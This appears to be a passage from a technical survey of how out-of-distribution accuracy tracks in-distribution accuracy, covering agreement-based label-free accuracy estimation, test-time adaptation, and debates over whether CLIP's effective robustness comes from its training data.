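The paper reports an error of 2% or less where the pattern holds. This is fair for most shifts, but the error is well above 2% on CIFAR-10.2 and slightly above it on ImageNet-V2. Where the pattern fails, ALine-D's error is about five points. It still beats ATC there, although average confidence does better on iWildCam.

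More usefully, a developer can check how well the agreement line fits and distrust the estimate if the fit is poor. ATC and average confidence offer no such check. A developer also does not have to train dozens of networks. Using only checkpoints from a single training run, ALine-D was off by 2.19 points on CIFAR-10.1 and 3.61 on ImageNet-V2.

### When the two lines come apart

The original paper had no theory to explain these observed regularities. Lee, Moniri and colleagues (2023), in *Demystifying Disagreement-on-the-Line in High Dimensions*, supplied one for a much simpler model, a two-layer network whose first layer is random and fixed, so training fits only the second. The network predicts a number, the inputs are Gaussian, and the shift changes their covariance. Disagreement is the average squared difference between two networks' predictions.

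As the network gets wider, OOD disagreement becomes an exact linear function of ID disagreement if the network has more random features than training examples and is trained without a penalty on large weights. With a penalty, the relation is only approximately linear, and with fewer features than examples, there is no line. The line also disappears if the two networks share their random first layer and differ only in their training data. When there is a line, it has the same slope as the line for prediction error, but its offset can differ. The FMoW fits above look similar, but this result is about squared error in a toy network and does not explain them.

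A more serious problem is that, in their experiments on Camelyon17, the disagreements of these simple networks followed a line but the errors showed no clear trend. Disagreement depends only on the inputs and the models, so it cannot reveal a change in how labels relate to inputs. Baek and colleagues had tested deep networks on Camelyon17 and found both trends weak. A straight agreement line is therefore good evidence of a straight accuracy line for the kinds of networks and shifts researchers have tested, but not proof.

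The theory also does not explain why separately trained networks agree as much as they do. *Model Agreement via Anchoring* (2026) points out that the earlier work gives no conditions under which they will agree, and tries to find some.

### Restoring the line by adapting the models

A developer may be able to improve a poor agreement line by changing the models. Test-time adaptation updates a trained model on the unlabelled OOD data it has to classify. TENT, for example, makes a network's predictions more confident by adjusting the layers that rescale its internal signals. *Test-Time Adaptation Induces Stronger Accuracy and Agreement-on-the-Line* (Kim, Sun and colleagues, 2023) tested seven such methods on more than 30 architectures.

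On Camelyon17, adaptation raised R² from 0.33 to 0.97 for accuracy and from 0.15 to 0.97 for agreement. With TENT, ALine-D's error fell from 13.5 to 2.3 points, and the share of patches the models misclassified fell from 34% to 14%. The linear fits on iWildCam also improved, but ALine-D's error stayed at about three points.

The explanation comes from the toy problem of Miller and colleagues, where all classifiers fall on one line if the shift only rescales the class means and the covariance. Kim and colleagues examined the features that networks feed into their last layer, for CIFAR-10 images with and without Gaussian noise. Before adaptation, the cosine similarity between clean and noisy features was 0.69 for the class means and 0.75 for the covariances, where 1 would mean they differed only in scale. After the simplest adaptation method, these rose to 0.99 and 0.97. The remaining change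 in scale implied a slope of 0.751, and the measured slope was 0.758.

On ImageNet images with shot noise, the adapted models followed a close line even though they were still about 40 points less accurate than on clean images, so adaptation does not work merely by closing the gap between ID and OOD accuracy. It also matters which part of the network changes. A method that adapts only the last layer reached an R² of just 0.46 for agreement. The estimates apply to the adapted models, so a hospital that wants to keep its original classifier unchanged can't use them.

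### Fine-tuned models need the right kind of variety

Many developers now start from a foundation model, a large network pretrained on broad data, and fine-tune it lightly. Copies fine-tuned from the same base model may make such similar mistakes that their agreement hardly falls on OOD data, even when their accuracy does. In *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024), Saxena and colleagues tried three ways of making the copies differ: starting the last layer from different random values, shuffling the training data, and training on different random subsets.

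Only the random last layers reliably made the agreement line match the accuracy line. With shuffled data or subsets, the agreements still fitted a line, but it was too close to the diagonal, so the OOD estimates came out too high. A good linear fit is therefore not enough here to show that the estimates are accurate. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, with classifiers trained on top of CLIP (a model pretrained on images and their captions), ALine-D's estimates were off by 15% of the true accuracy with random last layers, 37% with shuffled data and 36% with subsets. For networks trained from scratch for many epochs, any of the three sources of variety was enough to make the lines match.

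The match is not strictly limited to neural networks, although Baek and colleagues had thought it was. It also appeared in the linear CLIP classifiers, because they used features that a neural network had learned.

For language tasks, the models being compared can also come from different base models. Saxena and colleagues fine-tuned models from the OPT, GPT and Llama families, which differ in their pretraining data. All of them fell on the same accuracy line, with a matching agreement line. The method failed without fine-tuning. Checkpoints of one language model, tested zero-shot, showed only a weak linear trend.

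The study also shows that the check has to be strict. It treated ALine as reliable only where the agreement line had an R² above 0.95. On ImageNet images with Gaussian noise, where the R² was 0.89, ALine's estimates were off by 50% of the true accuracy, compared with 13% for ATC.

### How well label-free estimates work on natural shifts

*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025), the broadest comparison so far, tested ten label-free methods on 29 OOD datasets with 1,444 models. It used rank correlation to measure how well each method ranked the models. Most methods did well on artificial corruptions, which earlier papers had mainly used for testing, but poorly on many natural shifts.

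The agreement method passed the benchmark's correlation threshold of 0.7 on 20 of the 29 datasets, more than any other method. It scored 0.99 on CIFAR-10-C and 0.86 on FMoW, but only 0.51 on iWildCam and −0.64 on Camelyon17, where the models it ranked highest tended to be the worst. It also failed on chest X-rays of ill women (−0.53) and photographs of blond men (0.16), two groups for which the training data contain misleading cues. Models that learn the same misleading cue can agree with each other and all be wrong.

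These scores measure only ranking, so a method that overestimated every model's accuracy by 20 points would still get a perfect rank correlation. The scores also may not show how ALine itself would do, because Yu and colleagues credit the method tested to Baek and colleagues but describe it as relying on an older idea, that agreement equals accuracy.

Other methods estimate accuracy from a single model's outputs. *ALSA* (Liu, Baktashmotlagh and colleagues, 2025) uses the raw scores that a network gives each class before converting them to probabilities. It learns from labelled ID data where in score space predictions tend to be right or wrong. Its estimate of OOD accuracy is the average estimated chance of being right across the OOD examples. Its error stayed below ten points on every dataset tested. On Office-31, whose images come from three sources, it was off by 7.8 points and ATC by 41.6.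 But ATC did better on CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-V2, and the comparison did not include ALine.

No method for estimating accuracy from unlabelled data can work on every shift. Garg and colleagues proved that, even with unlimited data, unlabelled OOD data determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy only if assumptions about the shift also determine how labels depend on inputs in the new data.

Suppose half the patients at one hospital are ill, and a test is positive for 90% of ill patients and 40% of healthy ones. A classifier that follows the test is right 75% of the time. At a second hospital, 80% of the tests are positive. If the test works as before but more patients are ill, the classifier is right 84% of the time. If instead a patient with a given result is as likely to be ill as at the first hospital, it is right only 73% of the time. The unlabelled data are identical in both cases,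 so any set of models would make the same predictions and agree equally often. To tell the cases apart, the second hospital needs some labels or outside knowledge of what changed.

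## Do CLIP and other pretrained models rise above the line?

Where a dataset does show a line, researchers can use it as a baseline. A model above the line does better on the shifted data than its ID accuracy predicts. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, called the height above the line effective robustness. For a model f it is

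ρ(f) = OOD accuracy of f − β(ID accuracy of f)

where β gives the OOD accuracy that the line predicts. They fitted β to ordinary ImageNet models on the logit scale, log(p/(1 − p)), which gives almost the same lines as the probit scale.

Raw OOD accuracy depends on both how accurate a model was before the shift and how much accuracy it lost. Suppose one model drops from 80% to 75% under a shift and another drops from 90% to 76%. The second is one point more accurate on the new data, but it was ten points ahead on the original data.

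CLIP made effective robustness a well-known measure. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) report in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* that a typical ImageNet model loses about 12 points of accuracy on ImageNet-V2, while CLIP loses about 6. At 75% accuracy on ImageNet, the line therefore predicts about 63% on ImageNet-V2, but CLIP scores about 69%, which gives it an effective robustness of about 6 points.

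A model with positive ρ isn't necessarily useful, because a training method can raise ρ while lowering both ID and OOD accuracy. Taori and colleagues therefore also measured relative robustness, which is how much the method changes a model's OOD accuracy. On a test set of video frames, models trained to resist adversarial attacks averaged 6.7 points above the line. But versions of one standard network trained this way were on average 8.5 points less accurate on those frames than the ordinary version.

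Before CLIP, gains on natural shifts were small. Among 204 ImageNet models, only training on larger and more diverse data helped on several natural shifts, and it helped unevenly. A network trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes instead of the usual 1,000 was 2.1 points above the ImageNet-V2 line, while another trained on JFT, Google's private collection of 300 million images, was 0.2 points below it. Effective robustness to adversarial attacks was almost uncorrelated with effective robustness on ImageNet-V2 (−0.05). Something similar seems to hold for CLIP. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) reports that a version hardened against attacks does worse than ordinary CLIP on most natural but difficult images.

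### Pretraining does not always move a model off the line

Miller and colleagues compared pretrained models with models trained only on the ID data. The result depended on the task and on how they used the pretrained model. In the table below, a linear probe is a linear classifier trained on a network's frozen features.

| Pretrained model | How they used it | Shift | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
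| ImageNet networks | fine-tuned | CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-10.2 | on the line |
| ImageNet networks | fine-tuned | FMoW satellite images | on the line |
| ImageNet networks | fine-tuned | iWildCam | on a different line |
| ImageNet networks | zero-shot | CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-10.2 | above the line |
| CLIP | zero-shot | CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-10.2 | slightly above |
| CLIP | zero-shot | ImageNet to ImageNet-V2 and others | well above |
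| CLIP | linear probe | CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-10.2 | above the line |
| CLIP | linear probe | FMoW satellite images | close to the line |

Even where the fine-tuned networks stayed on the line, pretraining helped by raising accuracy both in and out of distribution. Miller and his coauthors guessed that iWildCam differs because ImageNet shows animals and objects from many angles, which helps with a camera in a new position, whereas satellite images are all taken from directly overhead. They offered a similar explanation for CLIP, whose web images contain many cats and trucks but few satellite views. Neither guess has been tested in a controlled experiment, but both fit their Gaussian model, in which extra data help if they carry information about the shift.

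On iWildCam, the line also depended on weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Fine-tuned models with weight decay tended to lie above the trend for those without it. But the best models on both old and new cameras were trained without weight decay, so here too a higher position relative to the line did not mean a better model.

The zero-shot ImageNet networks were never trained on CIFAR-10, so their training gave them no particular advantage on it over CIFAR-10.2. Their line was closer to the diagonal than the line for models trained on CIFAR-10, but still below it. The usual drop in accuracy therefore seems to come partly from fitting CIFAR-10 too specifically and partly from CIFAR-10.2 containing harder images.

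Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021), in *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, studied how effective robustness changes between the zero-shot and the fully fine-tuned state. They fine-tuned JFT-pretrained networks on ImageNet and measured it after every epoch. It rose until partway through fine-tuning, then declined. By the end it had vanished on ImageNet-V2, but some remained on ObjectNet (household objects against unusual backgrounds) and ImageNet-R (paintings, sculptures and other renditions). Networks that started from random weights never showed a significant gain.

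As the models lost effective robustness, their OOD accuracy still rose, but by less than the line predicted from the rise in ID accuracy. Stopping training when effective robustness peaked would therefore produce a model that is less accurate on both ID and OOD data than one trained for longer.

Andreassen and colleagues tried several ways of keeping the gain, and none worked. In one test, they fine-tuned an ImageNet network on CIFAR-10 while continuing to show it ImageNet images. The network kept 63% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 39% without those images, but its effective robustness was no higher. Retaining accuracy on the old task is apparently not what puts a model above the line.

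At their peak, these networks also made different mistakes from ordinary models. Every ordinary model in the comparison misclassified the same 4.8% of the ImageNet test images, but the best pretrained network got about a tenth of those right and zero-shot CLIP about 8%. Mania and Sra's explanation of the line requires that a weaker model is rarely right where a stronger one is wrong, and these results violate that condition.

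### Where CLIP's gain comes from

CLIP differs from an ordinary classifier in several ways. OpenAI trained it on 400 million captioned images from the web. Its contrastive training loss makes the numerical representation of each image similar to that of its own caption and different from those of other captions. To classify an image zero-shot, CLIP compares it with phrases such as "a photo of a dog" and picks the closest.

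Fang and colleagues tested five possible causes of the gain:

- **Training set size.** Earlier experiments had largely ruled this out, since more data from the same source only moves a model along the line.
- **Captions during training.** Models trained with captions were no more robust than classifiers trained on the same images with class labels.
- **Phrases at test time.** Some wordings raised effective robustness, but only by lowering accuracy, in the same way as mixing in random guesses.
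- **The contrastive loss.** Networks trained on ImageNet images with several contrastive methods showed little or no gain.
- **The training distribution.** Changing where the images came from did change effective robustness.

To test whether captions mattered, the researchers needed images with both captions and reliable labels. Much of ImageNet came from the photo site Flickr, so they recovered the titles, descriptions and tags of 463,622 training images and called the result ImageNet-Captions. They trained a small CLIP on the images and text, and a classifier with the same image network on the images and labels. Both models followed roughly the same lines, far below OpenAI's CLIP. Starting the small CLIP from OpenAI's trained text network raised its accuracy but not its effective robustness.

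This is a well-controlled comparison, but the models were weak. With the fullest captions, the small CLIP reached only 31.5% on ImageNet.

A second experiment used data that do produce a gain, 15 million captioned Flickr photographs from the YFCC collection. The researchers pretrained a network on the images alone, then fine-tuned it as a classifier on the 1.7 million photographs whose captions named exactly one ImageNet class. It scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted test sets. A CLIP model trained on all the captions scored 37.9% and 19.9%, with similar effective robustness. The network did not need to learn from language to get the gain, although captions still supplied its labels.

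Fang and colleagues concluded that the training distribution explains nearly all of CLIP's robustness. They did not identify which property of the distribution matters. A diverse training set might teach a network more general features, or it might contain the kinds of images that appear in the "shifted" tests.

Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, separated these explanations for one kind of shift, from photographs to renditions such as sketches and paintings. They hand-labelled 19,000 images from LAION, a public collection of captioned web images, and trained classifiers to tell photographs from renditions. They set the classifiers to be right on 98% of the images they selected, which gave them 57 million photographs and 16 million renditions. They also removed images of the wrong style from the test sets.

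They then trained CLIP models from scratch on 57 million images each. The table gives average accuracy on the cleaned test sets.

| Training images | Natural test images | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 44 million natural, 13 million renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |

When CLIP was trained without renditions such as sketches and art, it lost more than half its accuracy on them and did slightly better on photographs. Its effective robustness also fell sharply on renditions, but on natural test sets it matched that of CLIP models trained on ordinary LAION data. CLIP's large gains on sketches and art therefore depend heavily on seeing such images in training. Its smaller gains on new photographs need another explanation, perhaps the variety of the photographs it was trained on.

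An earlier attempt to rule out such overlap removed LAION images that closely resembled test images, and CLIP still did well. But Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that at least 6.4% of the remaining images were renditions, so the filtered data still contained images in the same style as the test images.

### A different baseline makes most of the gain disappear

All these gains are measured using ImageNet accuracy as ID accuracy, although CLIP was not trained on ImageNet. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) argues that this makes the comparison unfair.

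They compared models trained on ImageNet with CLIP models trained on YFCC, using ImageNet-V2 as the OOD test. When they plotted OOD accuracy against ImageNet accuracy, the YFCC models mostly lay above the ImageNet models. When they plotted the same OOD accuracies against accuracy on held-out YFCC images, the ImageNet models mostly lay above the YFCC models.

A made-up example shows why. Two models both score 60% on a new test set. The first, trained on ImageNet, scores 72% on ImageNet and 50% on YFCC. The second, trained on YFCC, scores 66% on ImageNet and 65% on YFCC. Any rising line that predicts accuracy on the new test set from ImageNet accuracy predicts a lower score for the second model, so the second looks more robust. If the line uses YFCC accuracy instead, the first looks more robust. Each model looks more robust when the prediction is based on the dataset it did not train on, because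 it scores lower than the other model there.

Shi and colleagues' remedy is to predict OOD accuracy from both ID accuracies, x and y:

logit(predicted OOD accuracy) = a · logit(x) + b · logit(y) + c

This replaces the line with a plane, and effective robustness becomes a model's height above the plane. To fit the plane, they trained models on each dataset alone and on mixtures of the two. The table gives their results for ImageNet and LAION. The R² columns cover all 107 models, and the gain columns cover the 14 trained only on LAION.

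| OOD test set | R², line | R², plane | LAION gain, line | LAION gain, plane |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.992 | 0.999 | 1.42 | −0.03 |
| ImageNet-R | 0.216 | 0.982 | 9.48 | −0.65 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 0.281 | 0.937 | 8.71 | −1.10 |
| ObjectNet | 0.849 | 0.906 | 4.24 | 1.77 |
| Average gain | | | 5.96 | 0.00 |

Unlike Taori and colleagues, they fitted the line to all the models together, so it ran between the two groups. The ImageNet models averaged 5.05 points below it, which puts the original gap between the groups at about 11 points. Both groups' average deviation from the plane was almost exactly zero.

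The same correction removes most of the advantage that zero-shot ImageNet networks have on re-creations of CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10.2, their average advantage fell from 3.91 to 0.56 points when the baseline included ImageNet accuracy.

A plane with an extra variable always fits at least as well as a line, so part of the rise in R² from 0.216 to 0.982 is automatic, but the rise is far larger than the extra variable alone would explain. The plane also worked fairly well for models that weren't used to fit it. Other researchers' CLIP models trained on LAION averaged 22.6 points above the line but only 1.3 above the plane, though a gap of 7.5 points remained on ImageNet-R.

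The plane shows that, on average, CLIP does no better on new data than its accuracy on both training sources would suggest. It is less clear that CLIP therefore has no extra robustness, which is what Shi and colleagues conclude. A model scores well on LAION images largely because it trained on LAION, so controlling for that score also removes much of the benefit that Fang and colleagues had found in training on broad data.

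The method has practical limits too. It requires knowing what each model trained on, which rules out models with private training data, such as OpenAI's original CLIP. It also assumes that the two ID sets are closer to each other than to the OOD sets. And the "OOD" sets may not be OOD for a model trained on the web. The experiments with renditions later showed how serious this problem is. LAION models gained most on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, which both consist of renditions.

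Some models also stay above the plane. WiSE-FT averages the weights of a pretrained model with those of its fine-tuned copy, to keep some of the robustness that fine-tuning erodes. LAION models treated this way stayed an average of 4.68 points above the plane. Nearly all of this gain came from sketches (10.2 points) and renditions (7.4), with less than one point on ImageNet-V2 or ObjectNet. Ordinary fine-tuning also left a gain of 7.5 points on sketches, so the sketch gain is not all due to WiSE-FT. Shi and colleagues drew no firm conclusion, because it is unclear what counts as the training distribution of a weight-averaged model.

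Both sides find that models trained on the same data tend to share a line, and that the training data account for the differences between CLIP and ImageNet models. Neither disputes that CLIP scores higher on these test sets than an ImageNet model with the same ImageNet accuracy. They disagree about whether an advantage from broader training data should count as robustness.

Work from 2026 still often reports raw accuracy on the same test sets. *Bridging CLIP with DINO* (2026) reports that its way of adapting CLIP beats the strongest earlier method by 0.7 to 1.7 points on four of them. *CLIMP* (2026) argues that architecture can matter more than the amount of data. It replaces CLIP's usual transformer networks with a design called Mamba, and on one ImageNet variant its models beat a CLIP model trained on 167 times as much data. These raw scores can show which model is most accurate on a test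 set, but not whether it rises above a line. *CLIMP*'s comparison also changes the source of the data along with the amount, so it is weak evidence against Fang and colleagues.

### Language models

The same dependence on training data appears in language models. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, compared more than 6,000 checkpoints by their loss, which measures how poorly a model predicts text and is lower for better models. They found that the loss on one dataset predicts the loss on another through a curve of the form

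L₂ ≈ K · (L₁ − E₁)^κ + E₂

where E₁ and E₂ are the lowest losses the model could reach on each dataset, and K and κ come from the fit. Changing the pretraining data moved the curve substantially. Replacing a transformer with Mamba barely moved it, and neither model size nor the optimizer settings made much difference.

This supports the view that data matter more than architecture, but it concerns loss rather than accuracy. One Mamba model's loss followed its curve on a set of difficult science questions, although the model never answered them better than chance. The plots also use the loss on one fixed dataset as the horizontal axis, even for models trained on other data. That resembles the practice Shi and colleagues criticized, though the researchers report that the choice did not affect their results.

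If effective robustness were a general property of a model, a model above the line on one test set would tend to be above it on others. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) tested this within individual language models. They fine-tuned models from two families, OPT and OLMo2, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. During fine-tuning, they repeatedly measured accuracy on the ID data and on seven OOD test sets.

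For each OOD set, they fitted a curve that predicts OOD accuracy from ID accuracy and took the difference between actual and predicted accuracy. This difference is much like effective robustness, except that the baseline comes from checkpoints of one model instead of a collection of models. They then measured how these differences correlate between pairs of test sets.

They found no general pattern. Scores on the same two test sets could be positively correlated for one model and negatively correlated for another, and larger models were no more consistent. Final scores also varied between test sets. After fine-tuning, the largest OPT model they tested, with 30 billion parameters, scored 86.0% on one OOD set and 49.7% on another, where guessing gives 50%.

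Some of the inconsistency may be noise. Several OPT models stayed near chance on some test sets throughout, so the differences there may be mostly random. The study also covers only one language task, with at most 128 training examples per run. Even so, its results don't support treating effective robustness on one test set as evidence of robustness in general. CLIP's gains also vary by test set, from large on ImageNet-R to almost nothing on satellite images.
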